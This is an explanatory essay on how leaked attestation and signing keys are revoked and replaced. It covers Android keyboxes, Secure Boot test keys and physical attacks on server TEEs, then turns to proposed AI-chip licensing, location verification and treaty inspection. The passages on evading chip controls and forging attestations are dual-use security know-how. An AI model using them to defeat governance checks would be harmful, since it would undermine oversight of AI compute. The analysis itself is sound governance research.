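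Phones have been able to produce these statements since Android 7.0. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that manufacturers had to install a "batch" attestation key from Google in each phone with Android 8.0 or later. All the phones in a batch share the same key to protect privacy, because companies could use a permanent key unique to one phone to recognise it across apps. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) puts the minimum at 100,000 phones per key.

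The factory was often the weak point, because Google sent secret keys to manufacturers, who loaded them into phones on the production line. *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide by A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation-checking software, explains that manufacturers normally encrypt the file holding a phone's attestation key so that only that phone can use it. Test software can also load an unencrypted file, and if a manufacturer ships phones with one, anyone who copies it can use the key on another device. Google forbids this, but fully automated certification checks cannot generally detect it.

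Many people who buy these keys have modified their own phones and want to keep using apps that require an unmodified one. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are a poor tool for large criminal campaigns, because phishing is cheaper and doesn't require a steady supply of unrevoked keys. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) says that fraudsters already use leaked keys to get through banks' online identity checks. Licel has an interest in saying this because it sells protection against such fraud. The claim is still plausible, because a fraudster who wants a few valuable accounts needs far fewer keys than someone spreading malware to millions of phones.

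### Days after discovery, or months after the leak

Google publishes an online list of the attestation certificates it has revoked. A bank's server looks up each certificate in the phone's chain and rejects the phone if any are on the list. The phone does not have to receive or install anything, so revocation works equally well against old and new models.

According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google typically adds a leaked key to the list within several days of its discovery. AACS LA took at least 100 days for each of its first four revocations. In rare cases Google takes longer, usually when it can first give the affected phones new keys. It also considers how many phones a revocation would affect. Entries on the list have no field for that number, so outsiders cannot use the list to count the phones that have lost their attestation.

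Google's figure starts at discovery, but the key may have leaked much earlier. Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data, spotting them on public websites and receiving reports from researchers. Someone who uses a stolen key sparingly could escape notice for a long time. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that black-market keys last from days to a couple of weeks once many people use them. Licel says it sees misused keys an average of two months before Google revokes them, but it gives no supporting data. Both may be right, since widely used keys would attract attention first.

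The German interior ministry (BMI)'s *MDVM Concept*, a design for the state's digital identity wallet, addresses this gap. It refers to documented cases in which leaked keys still worked because Google had not yet revoked them. The wallet will therefore have its own blocklist of publicly leaked keys. Because no blocklist can contain keys that have leaked privately, the app is also meant to look for signs that someone has tampered with the phone.

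A device that checks attestations without an internet connection cannot fetch the latest revocation list. Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally* describes a change to Android's code that lets such a device rely on an earlier check of the certificates for up to 30 days. If Google revokes a key the day after that check, the device could keep accepting it for another 29 days.

### The owners of the other phones

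Revoking a batch key stops the thief from using it, but it also makes every legitimate phone in the batch fail the check. With 100,000 phones to a key, ten leaks could affect a million owners who did nothing wrong and can't fix the problem themselves. Their phones can still make calls and browse the web, but banking apps may not run.

Owners of some older Google Pixel phones have lost contactless payments in a similar way, though it is unclear whether a leaked key was the reason. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected several explanations but warns that support staff and forum experts may not be reliable sources. A Google support worker reportedly told one owner that a bug affected 17,000 users and could not be fixed. A volunteer expert on Google's forum said that Google had found severe security problems in the Pixel 4 range and withdrawn its trust in those phones. A message that appears to come from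 Google support gave stricter payment requirements as the reason and offered €95 off a new Pixel.

Age alone can also make a phone fail. Google announced that from May 2025 its strongest integrity check would require phones running Android 13 or later to have a security update from the past year. Pixel 4 phones stopped receiving updates in October 2022. But some owners of the older Pixel 3 say their phones pass, so the update rule cannot fully explain which phones fail.

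### Keys that last two weeks

Google has since redesigned the system so that it no longer sends secrets to factories. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, sets out the new method, called remote key provisioning:

1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair inside its secure hardware. The factory reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates a supply of attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs this request with its permanent private key.
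3. Google checks the signature and sends back certificates that soon expire.
4. The phone repeats the request when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Bires expected the certificates to last up to two months. According to Google's paper on digital credentials, phones were changing their keys every 14 days by August 2026. Each app gets a different attestation key, so phones no longer need to share a key for privacy.

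If attackers find a flaw in a phone model, Google can stop issuing certificates to phones that run the faulty software and resume once their owners install a fix. It can also revoke a single phone. With batch keys, an owner whose phone shared a revoked key could not recover by installing a fix.

Google says that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older method. But the new phones still contain a permanent secret, and someone who extracted it could request fresh certificates in that phone's name. Researchers did something similar when they used stolen SGX attestation keys to obtain the keys for Ultra HD discs. Because the secret belongs to one phone, Google could block the thief without affecting any other customer. There seems to be no public record of such a theft, so nobody outside Google has seen how well the recovery works.

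The change has also taken longer than planned. Bires said remote provisioning would be mandatory from Android 13, but according to Google's current documentation, it was still optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 must use it exclusively. Older phones with factory keys will be in use for years, and thieves can keep looking for keys in them. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with high security needs could accept only remotely provisioned keys, which would exclude all the older phones.

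Google replaced its root signing key for attestation in 2026. Phones with remote provisioning started receiving certificates under the new root in February and used only that root by 10 April. Phones with factory keys cannot switch, so every service has to trust both roots. According to Bayton, a guide to managing Android devices, a service that failed to add the new root now rejects most modern phones. This put honest users with newer phones at risk because of a service's mistake rather than a leak.

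### A test key in finished PCs

When a PC starts, its firmware, the software built into the motherboard, can check the signature on the first program before running it. This feature, Secure Boot, is meant to stop an attacker from loading malicious software before the operating system and its defences. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes three levels of control:

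| Level | Who normally controls it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | PC manufacturer | Which key exchange keys the PC accepts |
| Key exchange keys | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden software |
| Allowed and forbidden lists | Holders of key exchange keys | Which programs may run before the operating system |

American Megatrends International (AMI) writes firmware that many PC manufacturers build on. Its code came with a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which each manufacturer was supposed to replace with its own. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of products had gone on sale with the test key still in place, a failure it named PKfail. The private half of the most common test key had leaked on GitHub in 2022, according to TechSpot.

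The forbidden list can't stop an attacker who has the private platform key and already has enough control over a PC to change its settings. The attacker can approve a new key exchange key, use it to edit both lists, and remove any entry that Microsoft adds to the forbidden list. The only real repair is to replace the platform key in each machine. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, tells owners to install new firmware from the manufacturer. Microsoft and its partners have also released a tool that replaces the test key.

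Nobody knows how many PCs were affected, because the available figures are for firmware versions. Candid.Technology reports that more than 10% of the firmware in Binarly's collection had an untrusted platform key, with examples dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly then let the public upload firmware for testing. According to its slides for the security conference LABScon (2024), 791 of 10,095 uploads contained an untrusted key. That is 7.8%, although the slides give 8.5%. People chose what to upload, so the share among all PCs could be quite different. Binarly also found test keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines, where installing new firmware may be harder than on a laptop.

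Binarly told CERT/CC about the problem on 17 April 2024 and published it 98 days later. By then manufacturers had been shipping untrusted keys for twelve years. The German magazine c't had found the AMI key in small PCs from Mele and Zotac months earlier, and heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* says the mistake had been known for some time. The key's name contained a warning that anyone who looked at the key could read. The manufacturers did not act on it, and neither AMI nor Microsoft could replace the key in all the manufacturers' machines.

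PKfail harmed honest owners differently from a revoked Android key. Their PCs kept working, but Secure Boot no longer protected them as intended. Owners whose manufacturers have stopped supporting the machine can try the replacement tool, but only if they know about the problem.

### A short list that can stop a PC from starting

The forbidden list works against a faulty boot program when the keys above it are sound. But the list is stored in a small memory on the motherboard, typically with room for 32 kilobytes, while an AACS media key block can be more than thirty times that size. In 2020, researchers found a flaw in GRUB, a program that starts most Linux systems, and the entries added in response took up about a third of the list's space.

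A mistake on the forbidden list also does more harm than a mistake on a film disc's revocation list. If AACS LA revokes a player, its owner can still watch old films. If the forbidden list blocks a program that a PC needs in order to start, the owner can't use the PC normally until somebody changes the settings or replaces the program. Rescue discs and installation drives made before the change may stop working too. Microsoft therefore has to get replacement software onto PCs before it blocks the old version, and until then attackers can use the old version against anybody.

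### Microsoft's certificates from 2011

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace Secure Boot certificates on most Windows PCs sold since 2012 because the certificates, issued in 2011, were expiring. Their keys had not leaked. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) gives 24 and 27 June as the expiry dates for two of them. A third expired in October, according to a Microsoft notice copied by itelio, an IT company.

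Microsoft distributes the replacement certificates, which date from 2023, through Windows Update, and most supported PCs install them automatically. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without them will still start and operate normally, but will not be able to receive later protections for the boot process. These include updates to the forbidden list, so a PC without the new certificates may eventually be unable to accept new revocations.

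Some PCs could not get the new certificates. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* lists Windows 10 PCs not enrolled in Microsoft's extended update programme. Other PCs need new firmware from the manufacturer first. Notebookcheck warns that Windows can try to install the certificates on these PCs anyway and leave them in what Microsoft calls a degraded state. On 29 June, after the first two expiry dates had passed, Microsoft published advice for people whose PCs could not switch to the new certificates.

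If the key had leaked, Microsoft would have had to block the old certificate, because PCs that accept it also accept anything a thief signs with the key behind it. Blocking it would have risked leaving unprepared PCs unable to start.

A web browser can deal with a leaked signing key much faster. In October 2026 a researcher told Google that someone had obtained the private keys behind eight certificates of eMudhra, a company that certifies the identity of websites. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Google put the keys on a blocklist that Chrome downloads separately from its program updates. This protected users at once, without a browser restart. The block covers every certificate that depends on those keys, so eMudhra's legitimate customers would have had to get new ones, but they could do that online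 and nobody had to update any computer's firmware.

### Attestation keys in server chips

A company that rents a server may want proof that the data centre's operator cannot read its data. Server processors from Intel and AMD can provide this proof with protected memory and signed statements, as SGX did on PCs. Nvidia's graphics processors, which many companies use to run AI models, can produce similar statements.

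Intel and AMD chips can replace their keys. Each chip computes its key from a secret fixed in its silicon and the version numbers of its security software. When the maker fixes a flaw and the operator installs the update, the chip computes a new key, which the maker certifies. Nobody can calculate the new key from the old one, and customers can refuse statements signed under the old version. An Nvidia chip has an identity key from the factory. Customers check the chip's certificate with Nvidia's revocation service and compare its firmware with values that Nvidia publishes. A firmware update can fix faulty code, but if the identity key leaks, Nvidia has to revoke that chip.

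This works for software flaws if operators install the updates, but not if the attacker can obtain the key again afterwards. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys from current Intel chips and use them to sign false statements that passed as genuine. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the main processor.

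Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected server generations, from the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable to the Xeon 6, and says Intel's technology is not meant to prevent such physical attacks. Intel had said the same about two earlier reports that exposed SGX attestation keys on older chips. AMD takes the same view and plans no countermeasures, according to The Hacker News (2025). A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says Intel cannot fix the weakness by updating the chips' internal code. In 2026, researchers reported DDRop, another attack on both makers' server chips.

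The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries only about hackers on the network. But attestation is most useful to customers who do not trust the operator, and the operator always has physical access. Some sellers have promised these customers more than the chipmakers do. Wombatech (2025) quotes a claim from Nvidia that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counts more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false.

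Each server has a separate key, so an attacker has to get to every server whose key they want. But one key can be enough if customers accept a statement from any genuine chip. A dishonest operator can then extract one key, run all its customers' programs on ordinary machines and sign the statements with that key. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting only particular chips in data centres they have reason to trust.

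The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator who uses a stolen key only on its own customers has no reason to share it. The key may not turn up on websites and in attestations from many places, which is how Google can notice a leaked phone key. As far as is publicly known, no maker has revoked a server key because of these attacks, so customers have been left with weaker protection than they believed they had.

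### Which fleets can recover?

The table compares the two generations of Android keys, the PC test key and the server keys on five points:

| | Android factory keys | Android remote keys | PC test key | Server attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many devices share a key? | At least 100,000 phones | One phone per permanent key | Hundreds of products | One chip |
| How does revocation take effect? | Online, at the service that checks the phone | Online, and Google can withhold new certificates | By changing each PC | Online, at the customer's check |
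| Can the maker replace the key? | Only in some phones | Yes, every 14 days, except the permanent key | Yes, with new firmware or a tool | After a software flaw, but the physical weakness stays in the chip |
| Who bears the cost? | Every owner in the batch | Mainly owners of compromised phones | Owners who must update or stay exposed | Operators who must update, and customers who stay exposed |
| Does anyone notice a leak? | Usually, once many people use the key | No public case yet | Yes, but manufacturers did not act for years | Perhaps never |

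Chrome recovered best because Google could quickly change what every copy of the browser trusted, and the affected websites could get new certificates. Android's remote keys have the same two advantages and also limit the damage to one phone, so recovery should work well, though no public leak has tested it. With factory keys, Google can stop a known leak in days, but it can give the legitimate phones in the batch a new key only in some cases.

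Separate keys are not enough, because an attacker who can return to the same server chip gets the replacement key too. Being able to replace a key is not enough either. The PC test key could always be replaced, but each manufacturer had to prepare new firmware and each owner had to install it. SGX had a similar problem on film fans' computers.

Fast revocation also does little against a leak that nobody reports. Google took a few days to respond and Chrome's block was immediate, but both responses began only after somebody found the stolen keys. A thief who keeps a key for private use can delay that discovery for as long as the key is useful.

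## Could the keys of a global enforcement regime stay secret?

Several researchers and lawmakers want AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that train and run AI models, to carry keys like those in phones and servers. Suitable keys would let a government check where its exported chips had gone, and let the parties to a treaty check that nobody was training a forbidden model. But states would then be among the owners with a reason to extract or forge keys.

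### What the chips would have to do

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two functions. In verification, a chip signs a statement about its work, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the model or its data. With an operating licence, the chip stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing the licence.

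Other proposals would make chips prove roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means whoever signed it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Dorsey reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

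Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a licence in detail, building on ideas from CNAS and from Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND:

1. The regulator writes a short file with the chip's identifier, a licence number and an amount of use, measured in ticks of the chip's clock, and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware.
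3. The chip checks that the identifier is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the number, counts down the ticks as it works, and stops at zero.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ ticks, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion ticks a second. The file can reach the chip by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Petrie thought a firmware update could add the system to existing chips within a year.

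RAND also proposed restricting which chips can exchange data during a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar limit on how many chips an owner can connect. Large models need thousands of chips working together, so such a limit would keep a small licensed group from becoming part of a large unlicensed one.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the enclosure erases the private key the processor uses to sign its statements. The rules are software, which owners might have to update about every three months. Depending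 on the configuration, the chip's owner, a government or a group of states could have the power to change them.

A treaty could also start without controls built into chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, and built-in controls would come later.

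### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people from smuggling advanced American chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

Under a July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee (2025) website, the Commerce Department could require inspections at the customer's site, regular certificates from American companies that control the chips, location checks through a trusted server, or another method it finds suitable. None of the three named methods would let anyone turn a chip off.

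The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November, and the final version was due in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, using methods already feasible at the time of enactment.

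In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could use them too.

Nvidia's position on location checks is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

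A bill that only tracks chips does not permanently answer Reber's objection. If Petrie is right that a firmware update could add licences to chips already in use, a later government could use such an update to make tracked chips require permission to run.

### Four kinds of key

How much harm a leak would do depends on which key it is:

| Key | Earlier example | What a leak would permit | What would stop the thief |
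|---|---|---|---|
| A secret that all chips share | HDCP 2's global constant | Imitating any chip, if the secret is a chip's only proof of identity | A new secret in every chip |
| A master secret from which the authority makes each chip's key | The HDCP matrix | Imitating any chip, including chips that do not exist | New keys in every chip |
| One chip's attestation key | A key taken from a server | False statements in the name of that chip | Inspectors reject that chip's statements |
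| An authority's root signing key | The test key in PCs | Unlimited licences, or false software, for every chip that trusts the key | Every chip stops trusting the key |

Public-key cryptography makes the shared secret and the master secret unnecessary, because each chip can generate its own key pair, as newer Android phones do.

A chip can check licences without holding any secret. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. It checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit and, if it is valid, lets its portion of the chip work for a while. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

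However, using symmetric keys would effectively reintroduce a master secret. Petrie suggests them for some blocks, in case quantum computers one day break public-key cryptography. Each block would have its own 256-bit key, and the authority would have a list of all the keys. A thief who copied that list could license those blocks, but would still need signatures for the public-key blocks on the same chip.

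*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out a similar risk in one version of the sealed enclosure. The chip's firmware would be encrypted, and breaking the enclosure would destroy the key that decrypts it. But if every chip runs the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy, which a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply.

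An inspector who receives a signed statement also has to know that the key used to sign it belongs to a genuine chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains that the service checking such statements uses a database of public keys collected during manufacture. The database doesn't have to be secret, but it does have to be protected from false entries, because anyone who could add their own public key could make an ordinary computer pass for a licensed chip. As many as ten parties may handle a chip between the factory and the buyer.

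*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that today's attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector is unlikely to trust an American company to say which keys are real, and vice versa. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that every party that monitors production should publish its own list of real keys, so that anyone can compare the lists.

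### Who checks the key?

A leaked attestation key is a manageable problem if the inspectors learn of the leak. A computer near the landmark server could use the key to sign replies for a smuggled chip, making the chip appear to be in its approved data centre. But the inspectors decide which statements to believe, so they can reject that key the same day and ask the owner to show them the chip.

Each chip checks its own licences, so someone who stole the licence-signing key could forge licences for any chips they owned. People who copied films needed working keys for each new release, but someone who can forge licences needs nothing more from the regulator. The manufacturer can release firmware with a new public key, but an owner who is cheating will not install it.

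The security blocks make this worse in one respect, because the public key is part of the circuit and no update can change it. Petrie proposes using different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 100 equal batches, a stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. That is enough for a large cluster, and Petrie set out to prevent unauthorised use on that scale, so the batches would have to be smaller. Honest owners in the affected batch would at least be able to keep using their chips, whereas revoking an Android batch key cuts off every phone that shares it.

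The manufacturer's key needs as much protection as the regulator's. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A thief with the manufacturer's key could replace the regulator's public key or remove the licence check. Even if several governments shared control of the licence key, they would still depend on the manufacturer to protect its key.

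### Laboratories, insiders and time

The attackers in the AACS and HDCP cases were hobbyists, small companies and students. A state attacker would own the chips, employ specialists and face no risk of arrest at home. Petrie and Aarne judge that states could probably defeat the best protective enclosures available in 2025, though they could not estimate the cost per chip. University researchers have already extracted attestation keys from current server chips.

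States may also help design and make the chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a government could use this role to introduce a subtle weakness that only it knows about. Sharing the design with every party helps them find such weaknesses, but also gives each of them a full description of the protections it would have to defeat.

Some people inside the regime might leak its secrets on principle. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists many secret US National Security Agency documents because he objected to what the agency was doing. An engineer who thought that no government should control other people's computers might leak a licence key for a similar reason. A signing key is short enough to copy by hand, and strangers could spread it quickly once somebody published it, as they did with the AACS key in 2007.

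Petrie and Aarne give the less idealistic example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make cars pass emissions tests that they should have failed. The case suggests that a company can organise deception among dozens of people, and that a state could do so among hundreds whose job is secrecy.

The slow replacement of chips also helps attackers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI work, counting from when a manufacturer starts designing them. If a flaw were found in those chips, replacing them could take years again. Owners replace AI chips sooner than disc players, but replacement would slow down if the industry grew more slowly, which a treaty limiting AI development might well cause.

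### The keys at the centre

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) argued against giving governments a way to read all encrypted messages. One of its main arguments was that whoever held the keys would become a target for every capable attacker, and that a single theft could expose everybody at once. It cited the US Office of Personnel Management, where hackers had just stolen the records of millions of government employees.

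A licence key is less dangerous to the public than the keys they had in mind, because it cannot decrypt anybody's data. A thief could use it to run unlicensed chips, but not to read what other people's chips were doing. The key for signing firmware is more like the keys they had in mind, since false firmware could remove the controls and also spy on the owner.

In 2022 hackers stole two expired Nvidia code-signing certificates that Windows still accepted for some software. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including US government departments. A US review board reported the following year that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. A company whose key is stolen may therefore not know how long the thieves have had it.

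A signing key is safest in a vault with no network connection, but a licence key would be in constant use. Petrie's estimate for the security blocks is based on an assumed million chips and two licences per block per day. With 1,000 blocks in each chip, the authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. It could keep a root key offline and use it only to approve temporary signing keys, as companies that certify websites do. Each block would then need to check two signatures instead of one, and a stolen temporary key would work until it expired.

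Hiding the licence key too well is also dangerous, because if somebody destroyed every copy, all the chips that depend on it would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries, but each backup is another copy to guard.

The film industry has protected its central keys better than the keys in its devices. Neither AACS LA's private signing key nor its full tree of device keys seems to have leaked in about twenty years, and the HDCP matrix probably came from devices rather than a central leak. But intelligence services had little reason to steal AACS LA's keys, whereas several would want the key to the world's AI chips.

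### Splitting a key among states

One defence is to require several signatures on each update. Petrie and Aarne give a short program in which the chip counts the valid signatures from different approved signers and accepts the update only if there are enough. The signers never have to bring their private keys together, so a thief has to steal keys from several of them.

Suppose that five states each hold a key, and that each has a 10% chance of losing it to a thief over ten years, independently of the others. The number of signatures that a chip requires then has two effects:

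| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | States that must refuse before licences stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | All five |
| Three | 0.9% | Three |
| Five | 0.001% | One |

Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes it easier to block the system. The probabilities are also too optimistic if the states buy the same equipment for storing their keys, because one flaw could then expose them all. Splitting the key also doesn't prevent the signers from misusing it, since three allied states can approve anything if three signatures are enough.

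The firmware needs the same protection. In the flexHEG design, the processor that enforces the rules accepts new software only with the required signatures, so no manufacturer could change the firmware alone.

### Detection instead of secrecy

Inspectors can visit data centres, but they could not check the disc players in every home. The largest AI projects need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared sites through power consumption, supply records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, none of which depends on a key in the chip.

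Inspection also lowers the standard of protection a chip needs. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is good enough for verification if somebody inspects it. They say the old seals used in nuclear monitoring can apparently be beaten, but it would probably be difficult to do this unnoticed across a large part of a data centre. A chip could also send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate if it stopped.

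The inspectors have to arrive with little warning. Rehman, writing as a non-specialist, objects that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest owner move things before the visit. The objection is sound, because an owner who knew the date could use a copied key to make missing chips appear to be in place between visits, then fill the racks with borrowed chips on the day.

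Random checks work much better against large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest examining one in every thousand new devices in great detail. If the inspectors recognise every altered device they examine, their chance of finding at least one is:

| Altered devices | Chance of finding at least one |
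|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Whether sampling is good enough depends on what the violator wants. Aarne and Petrie note that training a powerful model in secret would take many compromised chips, but stealing an existing model might take only one that reveals its data. Sampling would probably catch the training project but miss the theft.

Regular licence renewal limits how long missing chips can be used. A government could hide chips and claim they were lost in transit, but it would gain little if the other parties could refuse new licences for exactly those chips, because they would stop working within weeks. Owners might stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

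Petrie and Aarne conclude that the system does not have to be perfectly secure as long as cheating is not worthwhile. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made violations less worthwhile through surprise inspections. But the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it, so the comparison supports the opposite view. Detection can replace secrecy only if the parties agree to real inspections, and states have often refused them.

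### One breach or many small losses

Under Felten's formula for AACS, C/(C + L), studios keep 80% of the value of protection if each break takes a year (C) and films lose their value over about 90 days (L). Studios can tolerate losing the rest because a studio that loses one film still earns money from the next.

Export controls are similar. If smugglers run a thousand chips on forged licences for a few months, they gain some computing power, but the controls still limit everybody else, so a regime that stops most smuggling has achieved most of its purpose.

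A thief can copy a stolen AI model endlessly, like a decrypted film, and nobody can take it back. But the model may keep its value for longer than the film. Models normally lose value as better ones appear, and a treaty that prevents better ones would preserve the stolen one's value. If a break happens every year and a model loses its value over about ten years, the formula gives only 9%.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose should be measured by the chance that no project to build an AI far more capable than people succeeds, rather than by a share of the value, because they believe that a single such project could lead to human extinction. If successful breaches came at random, once a year on average, the chance of ten years without one would be less than 1 in 20,000. A 90% chance would require an average gap of about 95 years between breaches, far longer than any consumer device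 has kept its keys secret.

However, a broken key is only the start of a forbidden project. The violator still has to gather chips and run them for some time without anyone noticing. Suppose that somebody defeats the controls once a year on average and then needs 120 days of undisturbed work, and that the inspectors are equally likely to discover the project on any day:

| Average time to discovery | Chance that a project lasts 120 days | Chance of ten years without a success |
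|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.8% | 83% |
| 60 days | 14% | 26% |
| 120 days | 37% | 3% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how often states would break the controls or how long a dangerous project would take, but they show how much depends on quick discovery. Cutting the time to discovery from 60 days to 30 raises the treaty's chance of success from 26% to 83%. Better-protected keys would have to make breaches more than seven times rarer to achieve the same improvement.

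The limit of 16 chips also makes sense in these terms. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ operations, which gives inspectors time to find them. A thousand would need 12 days. Revoking a key after the leak becomes known would probably be too late to stop a hidden cluster of that size, so the inspectors would have to notice the missing chips first.

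### Who may turn off another country's machines?

HDCP is a small precedent for political revocation. According to Crosby and colleagues, its 2001 licence allowed the licensing body to revoke a device if its private key had leaked or if the US National Security Agency asked. The owner of a revoked television could lose access to protected films. With AI chips, whoever could withhold licences might be able to shut down another country's data centres, including those that its hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on.

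No major state is likely to leave that decision to a rival, so Aarne and Petrie consider ways to share it. If every major state has to sign each new set of rules, none can impose rules on the others. But the rules expire to make owners install new ones, so a state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly freed its own chips from the controls, because its refusal would then disable only its rivals' chips.

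They therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules, but this creates a different opportunity to cheat. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres.

Licences raise the same problem. Aarne and Petrie propose making a licence valid if any one of several major states has signed it. No state could then be cut off unless all the major states agreed. But each of them could license its own hidden chips, so the licences would restrain companies, criminals and smaller countries much more than the states that hold the keys. A thief would also need to steal only one state's key to forge licences.

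Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs, to stop states from secretly signing two conflicting sets of rules. The key would have to stay secret even from the government that owns the device. That government could have its specialists work on the device for years in its own building, and if they extracted the key, it could sign whatever it liked without leaving a record.

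Chips could also be built to always allow a limited set of computations, even after their rules have expired. Small clusters could keep running, and so could models the parties had already approved as safe. A refusal to sign would then do less harm, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

They lean towards agreements in which chips only prove what they have done and nobody can turn them off. A state that catches another cheating can respond at once by leaving such an agreement, whereas under enforced rules its own chips would stay locked while the cheat moved ahead. There would be no licence key to steal and no revocation power to fight over. The agreement would still depend on the attestation key in each chip, and on governments being willing to act when an attestation turned out to be false.
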